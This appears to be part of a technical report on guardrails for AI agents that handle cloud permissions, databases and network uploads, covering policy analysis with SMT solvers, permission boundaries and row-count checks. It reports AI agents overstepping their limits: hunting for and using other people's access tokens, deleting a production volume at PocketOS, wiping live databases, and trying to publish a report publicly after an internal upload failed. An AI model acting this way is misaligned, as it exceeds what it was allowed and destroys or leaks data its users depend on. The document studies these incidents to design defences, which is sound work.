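
| Action | When it is harmless | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Make a storage bucket publicly readable | The bucket holds images for a public website | Whether the contents are meant for publication |
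| Bind an account to `cluster-admin`, which gives full control of a Kubernetes cluster | A new cluster needs its first administrator | Whether the recipient should be an administrator |
| Grant access with a wildcard (`*`) | A condition restricts access to the company's network | Which requests the whole policy permits |
| Assign a valid role that is broad | The user asked for that role | What the user asked for |
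| Read a secret | The program under repair uses it | Which program the task concerns, and which secrets it uses |
| Use a credential found in a file | The project keeps it there for this purpose | Who issued the credential, and for what |
| Add one small grant | The recipient has few other permissions | What the recipient can do with all grants combined |

Yang classes the public bucket and the `cluster-admin` binding as lexical threats, and in the AgentTrust experiment extra rules raised accuracy on identity actions from 40% to 70%. But nobody can tell from the command that publishes a bucket whether the bucket is meant to be public. A rule still works because harmless cases are rare and delaying them briefly does little harm. If a company publishes a website's images once a year, it can have a person confirm the command.

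Matching a pattern is not enough to identify a dangerous wildcard, because legitimate policies often use wildcards too, and whether one is dangerous depends on the rest of the policy.

### One policy, three checks

Backes and colleagues use the example of a university that keeps an exam and its answers in a storage bucket called cs240. Students should be able to read the exam, and teaching assistants should be able to read both files. Somebody writes this policy (slightly simplified here):

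```
allow   anyone     read   cs240/*
deny    students   read   cs240/Answer.pdf
```

A text-pattern rule that looks for "anyone" correctly flags this policy. But it would also flag a policy that lets anyone read the files if the request comes from the university's private network. Some AWS customers had written checks like this, which Backes and colleagues call helpful but unsound because they don't fully account for the policy language's meaning.

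Exempting wildcards that come with a condition doesn't solve the problem. Another example in the paper has two policies for a message queue. Both let anyone send a message on condition that it comes from a source called "mytopic", but the second puts the prefix `ForAllValues` in front of the condition. A condition with this prefix also holds when a request names no source, so the second policy lets anyone send to the queue, even though the prefix sounds stricter. A rule that flags wildcards treats both policies the same, whether or not it exempts wildcards with a condition.

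**A logical analysis.** Backes and colleagues built a tool called Zelkova, which translates a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy permits. Write *p* for the principal and *r* for the file, and leave out the action, which is always "read". The policy above becomes:

*Y*: *r* is in cs240, and not (*p* = students and *r* = Answer.pdf)

What the university wanted is a different formula:

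*X*: (*p* = students and *r* = Exam.pdf) or (*p* = assistants and *r* = Exam.pdf or Answer.pdf)

Zelkova passes such formulas to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. To check whether *Y* permits everything in *X*, the solver looks for a request that makes *X* true and *Y* false. No such request exists, so everybody who should have access has it. The solver then looks for requests that *Y* permits and *X* does not, and there are many. For example, a student can read ClassRoster.pdf if it is in the same bucket, and a stranger can read the exam and even the answers, because the denial applies only to students.

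This covers every possible request, including requests for files that don't exist yet, without trying them one at a time. In a sample of a million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds, and AWS was already running it millions of times a day in 2018. But wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, and no known method for such problems is quick in every case. If the solvers run out of time, or the policy contains something Zelkova can't handle, it returns "unknown". A guardrail built on Zelkova would need a verdict for that result, and "review" seems the obvious one.

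Backes and colleagues conclude that the policy does not represent the user's intentions. The solver could show this only because it could compare the policy's formula, *Y*, with a formula for those intentions, *X*. If the department had wanted to put its course material on the open web, it would have intended strangers to have access. Nobody can tell from *Y* alone whether the department wanted that.

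The word "semantic" therefore has two senses in this field. In the title of the Zelkova paper, it refers to a policy's formal meaning, the set of requests it permits, which a solver can usually determine. Yang uses it for threats that depend on destination, scope, content or purpose. A solver can't tell whether a policy suits its purpose unless somebody first writes that purpose in logic.

Conflating the two senses makes judges seem more necessary than they are. A deterministic program easily tells the two queue policies apart, because their text contains the information needed to decide. Yang's account implies that a rule could not do this, since the policies look nearly the same but deserve opposite verdicts.

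### Writing the request down as a policy

AWS sells this kind of analysis through IAM Access Analyzer. The service also has basic validation, which AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes as testing a policy's grammar and its conformity with best practice. AWS added the logic-based checks later, announcing them in *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023). Companies can run these checks in the pipeline that deploys new policies, so that any policy that fails goes back to its author.

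AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes three checks. The first tests whether a revised policy permits anything the existing one does not. The second tests whether a policy grants specified access, such as the right to delete a database. The third tests whether it makes a resource public. In a worked example on its security blog, AWS compares two policies that grant the same actions, and the newer one fails because it lacks a condition that the older one had. A reviewer who compared only the lists of actions would have missed the missing condition.

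AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* ordinarily compares a new policy with the existing one, which would not help with the billing request. Anyone who asks for access wants access they don't already have, so the check would reject the correct grant along with the wrong one. But it can also compare a grant with a reference policy. A company could define "read-only billing" once in such a policy and have the check reject any grant that goes beyond it. The check would then reject the administrator role. It would also reject the finance role that can change payment details, which no text pattern would catch.

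Somebody or something still has to choose the reference policy, because "Can Dana see what we're spending?" might be a request for billing access or for a monthly summary by email. A language model is a reasonable tool for making that choice, but it is poor at working out everything a role permits, which the solver does better. The solver would also not detect that the agent had given a correct billing policy to the wrong Dana.

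AWS ran into the problem of intent with its human customers, too. *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services*, a 2020 conference talk, mentions the struggle of "getting users to specify correctness". Few customers can write security requirements in logic. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* explains that Access Analyzer instead works out what a customer's policies permit, and the customer then identifies which of that access they intended. This is much easier for people than writing the requirements, but they still have to decide what they intended.

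*Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) describes how AWS identifies public access without asking the customer for extra information. The analysis extracts the accounts, networks and users that a policy names, and treats these as the parties the owner trusts. If the policy also lets in others, such as any AWS account, it counts as public. This infers the owner's intent from the text of the policy, but network addresses complicate it. A policy that allows one large office network covers thousands of addresses, and it can look public if each address counts as a separate party. The owner of a public website also still has to confirm that they want public access.

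### Grants that add up to administrator power

Suppose a developer has permission to start programs on the company's servers. Months later, an agent handles a ticket to let the developer choose which role those programs run under. Both permissions are ordinary, but together they may let the developer run a program under an administrator's role, which amounts to being an administrator. Security engineers call this privilege escalation. An agent can cause it without any attacker being involved, even if it handles each ticket correctly when judged alone.

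Whether a grant is safe depends on what the recipient can do after the change, counting earlier grants. One way to check this is to map the account, with a point for each person, program and role, and an arrow from A to B wherever A can act with B's permissions. A new grant adds one or more arrows, and it is dangerous if they complete a path from somebody who should not be an administrator to an administrator's role.

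Neither the text of the latest grant nor the agent's conversation contains this information, since the other arrows may be years old. A judge that sees only the latest grant will miss the danger, however capable it is. A contextual rule that reads the account's current settings can trace the path without considering anyone's motives. It needs a list of who should be an administrator, and whoever writes the rule must think of every way one identity can act as another. If they overlook one, the rule will miss every path that relies on it.

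Comparing two policies isn't enough to detect escalation. Backes and colleagues note that the conditions under which AWS evaluates a request don't change during the evaluation, which makes a single request straightforward to analyse. Escalation takes several requests, and an early one can change what the later ones are allowed to do. *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning* similarly states that preventing escalation often requires analysing relationships between resources in different services. It adds that tools that rely on a policy's syntax produce both false positives and false negatives, and that a precise tool needs either strong policy reasoning of its own or a connection to an engine such as Zelkova.

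### Credentials the agent finds along the way

In a case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task. It began systematically searching configuration files and environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) for other access tokens instead of asking for help. Anthropic designed Claude Code's guardrail to block this, because the tokens might be meant for a different task.

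A careful engineer might open the same files after the same error, since an expired token in the configuration would explain it. The engineer would be looking for the token the program is supposed to use, while the agent was looking for any token that worked. A single file read looks the same in both cases, but a long run of reads in places unrelated to the failing program looks different, so a guardrail with access to earlier actions has an advantage here.

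Other reports suggest this was not a one-off. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, Anthropic reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company on "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use. The American Bazaar describes one case in which the model used a GitHub token that was not its own and another in which it used a Slack token it found in its environment. These second-hand accounts cover one model and don't indicate how often the model did this. A token that an agent had found also played a part in the deletion of a production database at PocketOS, a software company.

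Access control doesn't stop an agent from using a credential it has found, because the credential is valid and the service receiving it can't detect that the wrong program is presenting it. Whether the agent should use the credential depends on who issued it and for what purpose, but many tokens are just strings of characters with no record of either.

Anthropic's default rules address this indirectly. Claude may read a project's `.env` file, where developers commonly keep the project's keys, and send each key to the service it belongs to. The rules block it from scanning credential stores for usable tokens, printing a live credential into the conversation, or signing in to a cloud with the identity of the machine the agent is running on. In effect, they use a credential's location and matching service as evidence of its purpose. That is a decent inference for a project's own keys but a much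 weaker one on a shared server that holds several teams' tokens.

A company can remove some of the guesswork by recording which cloud project a task uses and which identity it should use there, as Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains. Until somebody does, the guardrail blocks requests for the host machine's own credentials. When permission depends on what the user said, the user must have described the exact action, according to the same page, so "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise overwriting its history. By that standard, "get the deployment working" doesn't authorise using a colleague's token. The standard is harder to apply than to state, and the guardrail still let through 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test.

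### What limits can prevent without judging intent

A different approach, which AWS recommends in *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*, is to assume that the agent will at some point do the worst its permissions allow. Nobody can list an agent's requests in advance, so AWS advises companies to ask how much harm the agent could do outside its intended use and to set its permissions accordingly.

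The tools for this all work by taking permissions away. A session policy can limit an agent to the one secret that the failing program uses, which deals with the theft of other secrets before the agent has started. A permission boundary is a policy that a security team attaches to a role to set the most that the role can ever do. If *P* is the set of requests that the role's own policies permit, *B* the set within the boundary and *S* the set within the session policy, the agent can make only the requests in all three:

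*P* ∩ *B* ∩ *S*

A mistake in one policy does no harm as long as another excludes the request. If somebody gives the role too many permissions, the boundary still limits what it can do. A boundary that excluded changes to permissions would have stopped the billing grant, regardless of what the user asked for or how Claude interpreted it. AWS also lets a central team set such a limit for every identity in an account at once.

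Boundaries work best on roles that only agents use. Developers often run an agent with their own login, and a boundary on that login restricts the developer as well. To distinguish the two, AWS marks requests that come through the tool servers it runs for agents. These servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* includes a sample policy that lets a developer's agent read stored files but not delete them, while the developer can still do both. A company could write a similar policy to stop agents from granting permissions.

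AWS adds the marker itself, so a caller can't forge it. A company that runs its own tool servers has to add a tag in its own code, and the tag is only as trustworthy as that code. The marker covers only requests that go through tool servers. When an agent has general command-line access to AWS, its requests look like the developer's own, and AWS says that companies then have to rely on the limits on the underlying role.

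Conditions like these are easy to get wrong. One of AWS's sample policies denies operations on Kubernetes clusters unless the request carries the name of the Kubernetes tool server. A "not equals" test in AWS's policy language also succeeds when the name is missing, so this policy would block an engineer who works without an agent. The corresponding sample in AWS's other post denies only requests that came through a tool server, so it doesn't affect the engineer. A solver could find this difference immediately. But AWS describes the first policy as allowing the operations "only when called through the EKS MCP server" (EKS is AWS's Kubernetes service). Taken literally, that description is accurate, so whether blocking the engineer is a mistake depends on what the reader wanted.

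### Agents whose job is to grant access

These limits are much less effective for the agent in the billing case, because its task was to give somebody access. An agent that handles such requests must be able to change permissions, and that ability makes its mistakes dangerous.

A boundary on the agent's own role limits what the agent can do, but not necessarily what access it can give to others. AWS policies can limit that too, by requiring every role the agent creates to have a boundary. But that boundary must allow every grant the agent might properly make. If the agent handles requests for billing data, the customer database and the deployment system, the boundary must allow access to all three, so it would not stop the agent from granting customer database access to someone who asked for billing data.

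If the legitimate requests need the permission sets *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, the cap must contain their union, *C*. When request *i* arrives, the agent can also grant permissions in *C* that are outside *R*ᵢ without crossing the cap. This surplus grows as the agent's work becomes more varied. If the agent sometimes has to appoint administrators, the cap excludes nothing.

Companies can reduce the agent's surplus permissions. They can let only people appoint administrators, since this should be rare. They can forbid the agent to raise its own permissions, which is a sound rule whatever the request, and Claude Code's guardrail has a version of it. They can also split the work among several agents with narrow permissions, so that the one handling billing requests can grant only billing access and could not have assigned the administrator role. But something would have to choose an agent for each request,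 and a mistake could send a request for billing data to the agent that controls the customer database.

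## Databases: the deletion at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The agent was working on a test copy of the system when it found a token that PocketOS used for managing web domains. The token also gave permission to delete whole disks.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blames Railway, which hosted the database, and the maker of the agent. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Abdelwahab agree about the request that deleted the data, but not about the token or the backups.

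### From a login problem to a deleted disk

The agent was the one built into Cursor, a code editor, and it was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where engineers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database on Railway.

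To do that it needed a token, and it found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and says he had no idea it could delete anything else. The agent then sent Railway a request with this instruction (Crane shortened the identifier):

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both PocketOS's production data and the backups.

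More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Monday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

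### What remains disputed

Some press reports describe the task differently. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources" and bypassed Railway's soft delete, which lets a deletion be reversed for a while. Crane's post mentions no such instruction, and the interface the agent used had no soft delete. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure. By Crane's account, the task did not involve live infrastructure, although the token gave access to it.

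It is also unclear how freely the agent was acting. Crane first wrote that it chose the deletion entirely on its own initiative. But a Hacker News commenter quoted a later post in which Crane said the agent "wasn't autonomous" and was in Cursor's plan mode. Crane says Cursor markets this mode as limiting an agent to reading until a person approves its plan. Either that limit failed or somebody approved something, and neither company's account shows which.

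Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab replies that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. He doesn't say which copy the recovered data came from. At least one copy survived, but PocketOS couldn't access it for three days.

Staging and production may have shared a volume. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment, such as staging. The deletion request names a volume and has no field for an environment. If both environments used the same volume, an attempt to delete the staging copy would have deleted the production copy too. Several Hacker News commenters assume the volume was shared, but neither company has confirmed it.

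### The "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle in its instructions. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record".

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model asked to explain itself produces text that fits the conversation so far. By then, this conversation included the deletion, the instructions and an upset user. An admission of carelessness fits it well, whether or not the agent made anything like a guess about staging before sending the request. The model can reread its earlier messages, but it has no log of the reasons behind them. A plan written before the deletion would be better evidence. Crane published the request and the later explanation, but nothing the agent wrote beforehand.

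The reply does contain one useful detail, a rule quoted from the agent's instructions, and Crane confirms that the wording is consistent with Cursor's. The rule forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway is not a git command, so the rule, taken literally, didn't cover what the agent did. A sensible reader would extend it to deleting a database, but a model may or may not do so on a given day, and Crane is right that a company can't treat such instructions as enforcement.

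### Which checks would have stopped it

The request contained the word `volumeDelete`, so a surface rule that sent every action with that word to a person would have caught the deletion. A rule that looked only for database commands would have missed it, because the agent never sent the database a command. But at a company where agents create and remove staging volumes all day, the `volumeDelete` rule would constantly interrupt the reviewer, who could not tell what was on the disk from an identifier such as `3d2c42fb`.

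Railway's interface lets a program list a project's volumes and look up the environment label of each instance. A contextual rule could use the identifier in the request to look up the volume's environment and block the deletion because the volume held production data. This would work even if the agent believed it was deleting something in staging, since the rule relies on Railway's record and not on the agent's description of the task.

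Crane and Abdelwahab both emphasise a narrower token as the remedy, but they disagree about whether one was available. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do everything. Abdelwahab answers that customers can limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS had the broadest kind because Railway's token page made that kind the easiest to pick. A token limited to staging would not have worked on a production volume, unless the two environments shared that volume.

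But these limits, as Abdelwahab describes them, restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. Crane wanted a token for managing the domains of a live service, and even the narrowest token that covered production could apparently have deleted the production volume. Railway does offer finer permissions through OAuth, a system for giving outside applications limited access to an account, but that would have been an odd choice for a script that adds domains. So a suitable token existed for staging, but probably not for managing production domains.

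Crane also wants Railway to demand a confirmation that no agent can complete alone. One Hacker News commenter objects that an agent in this state would have answered "yes". The objection holds for a prompt that goes back to the agent, but not for one that goes to an engineer's phone. It is harder to make sure the prompt shows the engineer enough to catch a mistake. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a Railway customer's own mistake on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A database had two volumes attached by accident, and the customer used the same `volumeDelete` request to remove one, but chose the one with the production data. The customer meant to delete a volume, and so would probably have answered yes to "Are you sure?"

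Another commenter has built interfaces with a better prompt. The first request for a dangerous change only returns a list of what the change would affect and a one-time code. The change goes ahead only if a second request includes the code, which stops working if anything on the list changes in the meantime. An agent can complete both steps, so a human checks the change only if someone adds that requirement, but the list still shows the words "production database" to whoever or whatever makes the decision.

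Amazon's cloud has a simpler safeguard called deletion protection, which prevents a database from being deleted until someone turns the setting off in a separate request. Agents may have good reasons to delete a database, but they rarely have a reason to turn off protection that a person deliberately turned on. A surface rule can therefore recognise and block that request while allowing ordinary deletions. The rule doesn't need to assess the database's importance, because the person who protected it already has.

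Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* recounts how Alexey Grigorev, a developer, added this kind of protection after losing his own database. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that builds and removes servers according to a stored description of them, and wanted the agent to remove duplicates from an unfinished setup. The agent ran Terraform's "destroy" operation, but the description it used also covered an older website, so it deleted both sites, 2.5 years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data in about a day. Anyone reviewing the command could tell from the word "destroy" that it would delete something, but would have needed to check the stored description to learn how much.

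### Forty-eight hours to change one's mind

Railway's main response was to make this kind of deletion reversible. It already kept volumes for 48 hours after people deleted them through its dashboard, the web page where they manage their projects, but it deleted them at once if the request came from a program, such as a script or an agent, as a Railway employee explained to antjanlaban. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now applies to requests from programs too, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays deleting the backups as well.

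The delay is the only one of these checks that needs no information about the action. It works the same way for an overeager agent, an honest mistake and a thief with a stolen token, provided somebody notices in time. A guardrail still has to allow or stop a deletion, but a wrong choice does much less harm.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can change the decision. Suppose a wrong permanent deletion costs a company $100,000, and having a person review a deletion costs $20 and catches every mistake. If *p* is the probability that a particular deletion is wrong, review is worth the money when

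*p* × 100,000 > 20

which means whenever *p* is above 1 in 5,000. Before letting a deletion through unreviewed, the guardrail would have to be 99.98% sure that it was harmless. No judge described so far comes near that.

Now add the delay, and suppose the company notices 99 out of 100 wrong deletions in time and reverses them, at a cost of $1,000 each in lost business. The average cost of a wrong deletion falls to

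0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 100,000 = $1,990

and review becomes worthwhile only when *p* is above about 1 in 100. The guardrail can be fifty times less certain and still make the right decision. More than half of the remaining $1,990 comes from the one deletion in a hundred that nobody notices, so an alert that goes out when a live volume is scheduled for deletion would be worth more than a cleverer judge.

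The recovery also has to work when somebody needs it. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes a team that accidentally deleted a development volume, reattached it to a service within the window, and still couldn't read the data. A delayed deletion can also look like a failure to the program that requested it. On the same help forum, alfer-svg complains in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* that every way of deleting a volume reported success while the volume stayed on the list. A pending deletion might look like this, and an agent that mistook it for a failure could try something more drastic.

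Abdelwahab's claim that "this issue can't happen moving forward" holds for deleting a volume, but the delay doesn't protect against losing data inside the database while the volume remains.

### A live database in the place of a scratch one

That seems to have happened three months later, on 28 July 2026, according to the *Prisma* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and authorised it to run commands and repair the database's structure. Supabase hosted the database, and the agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure.

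According to the fullest account, Antipov's (2026) Russian-language *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`. This command can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds from a project's saved migrations. The agent entered the live database's address in the field meant for the shadow database. Prisma emptied all 22 tables, deleting users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools, and started rebuilding the tables from an outdated set of migrations. Two tables weren't recreated at all because the old migrations didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

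The evidence for this event is weaker than for PocketOS. Antipov's article relies on the developer's Reddit post, and the AI Incident Database also attributes the event to a Reddit user's report. Neither Anthropic nor Supabase appears to have confirmed it. The mechanism is still plausible. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) appeared on Prisma's blog two days after the event. Madden calls losses of this kind tool failures, not really agent failures, and describes as a remedy a new version of Prisma with no shadow database or reset command. A similar but equally unverified story, *Critical Bug Report*, involves Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and another Supabase database, so the problem may not be limited to one company's models.

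The July command would have been harder for a guardrail to judge than the one at PocketOS, which contained the word "delete". "Diff", short for "difference", suggests a harmless comparison. The command also fitted the task, since the developer had asked for repairs to the database's structure and a comparison is a sensible first step. Approval would have been reasonable from a judge that was given the request and the command but not told which database the address belonged to.

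A contextual rule could easily have caught the command by looking up the address in the shadow field and blocking the command if that address belonged to a live database. No legitimate use of the command puts a live database there. Antipov lists `prisma migrate` among the operations that should require confirmation. A rule for that phrase would also have caught the command, but it would interrupt developers for every harmless comparison.

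### Sorting the threats

Most database instructions are written in SQL, where a statement names an operation, a table and usually a filter. A rule can easily recognise the operation, but most of the difficulty comes from the filter, the size of the table and which database the connection leads to.

| Action | Kind | Harmless version | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a schema (delete a named group of tables) | lexical | An automated test clears up after itself | Whether the database is live |
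| Grant superuser rights, which override all other limits | lexical | An engineer sets up a new server | Whether the recipient should run the database |
| Read a whole table | semantic | A monthly report | Which data the report needs |
| Export data to an outside destination | semantic | A delivery to the company's accountants | Who controls the destination |
| Delete rows with too wide a filter | semantic | A routine clean-up | How many rows the task calls for |
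| Run a migration in the wrong environment | semantic | The same migration on a test database | Which database the address leads to |

The first two actions count as lexical because most agents never need to perform them on a live system. Automated tests may create and drop a schema every few minutes, but an environment label lets the rule apply only to live databases.

A surface rule has little to match in the other four rows, which may partly explain why AgentTrust's rules did so badly on databases.

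### One DELETE statement on two tables

Suppose engineers have left 300 dummy accounts in a live table of 2 million customers, and somebody asks an agent to remove them. The agent writes this statement and tries it on a test database first:

```
DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%';
```

The percent signs stand for any text, so the filter matches every address that contains "test". The test table holds 200 invented customers, all with such addresses. The statement deletes all of them, which is harmless because they aren't real customers.

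The agent then runs the same statement on the live table. It deletes the 300 dummy accounts, and also every real customer whose address contains a word such as "contest" or "latest". If there are 5,700 such customers, the agent deletes 6,000 rows in total. The statement's text is identical both times, so no surface rule can distinguish the two runs.

Most databases can estimate how many rows a statement will match without running it. PostgreSQL, for example, does this with the `EXPLAIN` command. The guardrail could combine this estimate with an environment label in various ways. The last column of the table adds a corrected statement whose filter matches only the 300 dummy accounts. A good rule would allow the test deletion and the corrected one but stop the faulty live one.

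| Stop the statement if… | Test table, 200 rows matched | Live table, 6,000 matched | Live table, 300 matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| it matches more than 10,000 rows | runs | runs | runs |
| it matches more than 10% of the table | stops | runs | runs |
| the database is live | runs | stops | stops |
| the database is live and the statement matches over twice as many rows as the task calls for | runs | stops | runs |

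The percentage rule gets both of the identical statements wrong. It blocks the one on the test table, which matches every row, and allows the one on the live table, which matches only 0.3%. The environment label catches the faulty deletion, but it also stops the corrected one and would stop every other deletion on the live database, however small. Adding the row estimate lets the guardrail block large deletions of live data without blocking routine work.

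A limit of 1,000 rows would also have given the right answers here, but it would block a nightly job that clears 40,000 expired logins and allow a statement that deletes 300 real customers. A row count is of little use unless the guardrail has something to compare it with.

The expected number of rows has to come from the request or from a person. If the agent supplies it by counting the rows its own filter matches, it will report 6,000 and the check will pass. People often give no number ("get rid of the dummy accounts"). A guardrail could then show twenty of the matched rows to a language model acting as a judge, which would probably notice that most of them look like real people. This is a better use of the model than asking it whether the statement looks safe, because the rows provide the evidence it needs.

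Estimates can also be badly wrong, because the database relies on stored statistics that may be out of date and can only roughly estimate how many addresses contain a given run of letters. For an exact count, the guardrail can run a query that counts the rows matching the same filter without deleting them. Neither number includes rows in other tables that the database may delete automatically with each customer, such as bookings, so the guardrail has to count those separately.

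The label has to describe the database that the statement will actually reach. In the July case, the field was meant for a scratch database, so a guardrail that used the field's name as a label would have classified the data as disposable.

### Reading is not harmless either

A simple way to prevent wrong deletions is to give the agent a read-only role, which lets it query a database but not change it. Antipov recommends this as the default. It would have prevented the July loss, since Prisma could not have emptied the tables with read-only credentials. But the developer had asked for repairs, which need write access at some point. A company can let the agent investigate with read-only credentials and issue write credentials once somebody has approved a change.

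A read-only database role would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent never logged in to the database. It asked the hosting company to delete the disk that held the database, and the database's permissions don't control that.

Read-only access also leaves extraction open, meaning that an agent copies out data that should stay where it is. Compare two queries on the same 2 million customers:

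```
SELECT city, count(*) FROM customers GROUP BY city;
SELECT name, email, phone FROM customers;
```

The first query counts customers by city, and the second lists every customer with their contact details. A read-only role permits both. Both read the entire table, so a limit on rows read would allow or block both. A limit on rows returned can block only the second, because the first returns one row per city and the second returns 2 million rows. The number of rows returned is as easy to estimate as the number deleted.

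But a marketing department that writes to all its customers needs the second query, and the query doesn't show whether that department asked for it. The limit also has to apply to the whole task rather than to each query. An agent can read the full table in 20,000 queries of 100 rows each, and none of them would look unusual, because programs routinely fetch long lists in pages.

Companies can avoid some of these judgements by limiting what an agent can read. An agent that writes sales reports can work from a view, a virtual table that might contain counts by city but no names. For an agent that answers customers' questions, many databases can restrict each session to the rows of the customer who is asking, so even a bulk read returns only that customer's records. But an agent that looks for duplicate accounts has to compare names and addresses across the whole table, and the permission it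 needs to do that also lets it copy out everyone's details.

Once an agent has read the rows, they are in its context, and it could send them on with any other tool it has. The harm depends largely on where they go. Unlike the deletion of a volume, a leak of a customer list can't be reversed, because revoking the agent's access doesn't remove the copies outsiders already have. A 48-hour delay therefore reduces the loss only if it holds the data back before they leave. If a leak costs the same $100,000 as the permanent deletion in the earlier example, paying $20 for a person to check an export is worthwhile whenever the chance of a leak is above 1 in 5,000.

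## Networks: a report sent to a public site after an internal upload failed

Claude tried to upload a report to one of Anthropic's internal drives, and the upload failed. It then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's guardrail blocked this and prompted the user for what to do instead.

The file was the same both times, so a check that looked only at the file could not have distinguished the two uploads. The difference was in who could read it, since an internal drive is open to colleagues at most, while anyone can read a public site. Someone who agrees to an internal upload has not agreed to a public one, even if the internal upload fails.

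In a similar example from Anthropic, an agent tried to share a script by posting it on GitHub Gist, a site for publishing snippets of text. The guardrail treats this as data exfiltration, which means moving data somewhere it should not go, because the user may consider the script confidential. If the user does not mind, stopping the agent only leads to one unnecessary question, which is better than risking a leak that cannot be undone.

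A deny-list of public sites might also have caught the report. But Anthropic doesn't name the site, and many companies keep their private code on the same site where other people publish theirs. For those companies, the site's name alone doesn't show whether an upload is public or private.

An agent can also do harm on a network without sending any data, by changing who can connect to what. For example, opening a firewall may let somebody else take files. A guardrail needs different information to assess a firewall change than to assess an upload. Instead of details about a file and its destination, it needs details about how the rest of the network is set up and which connections people need.

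### Two uploads to the same approved host

Suppose an agent uses `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, to post anonymised performance figures to its team's monitoring service. An attacker gets another agent to use `curl` to send a folder of cloud credentials to the attacker's own server. The two commands send different files to different hosts, and a list of approved hosts would stop the theft. Yang presents the two actions as alike, but that is true only under a rule that checks only for the word `curl`.

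Yang also describes a harder pair of cases. In the safe one, an agent uploads a finished build of the company's software to an approved object store, a service that keeps files in containers called buckets. In the dangerous one, the agent sends a dump of secrets to a bucket in the same store that the attacker controls. The host is on the approved list in both cases. A large object store serves many customers, so a company that approves its host has in effect approved all of their buckets along with its own.

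A rule could separate these two uploads, although Yang concludes that only reasoning about what the agent is sending, and why, can do so. In Yang's description, the attacker controls the location and the file is full of secrets. It would be enough to check the store's record of who owns each bucket, or to scan the file for keys and access tokens, many of which have fixed formats. This fits the AgentTrust results, where extra rules raised accuracy on outgoing traffic from 52% to 65%.

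Some uploads remain hard even with both facts. In this table of invented cases, every upload goes to the approved store:

| Upload | Bucket's owner | Who can read it | Secrets in the file | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished build to the team's bucket | company | the team | no | allow |
| Dump of secrets to an outsider's bucket | outsider | unknown | yes | block |
| Dump of secrets to the public download page | company | anyone | yes | block |
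| Released build to the public download page | company | anyone | no | allow |
| Unreleased build to the public download page | company | anyone | no | block |

Checking the owner catches only the upload to the outsider's bucket. Scanning the file catches both dumps of secrets. But the released and unreleased builds have identical entries in every column except the verdict. To tell them apart, the guardrail would need a release schedule or an instruction from someone entitled to publish.

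Anthropic's report could easily have been a case like the unreleased build, because a confidential report need not contain anything that looks like a key, and a scanner might let it through. A scanner also can't read the contents of an encrypted backup, so the guardrail then has only the destination to check.

### Checking who owns the destination

Cloud customers can already enforce a check on ownership. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* defines a data perimeter as a set of limits that help ensure that only trusted identities reach trusted resources from expected networks. AWS's *Perimeter overview* writes this as a formula:

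access in the perimeter ⇒ (trusted identity) ∧ (trusted resource) ∧ (expected network)

Access inside the perimeter requires all three conditions, but a request that meets them may still be wrong. AWS calls the conditions "necessary (but not sufficient)".

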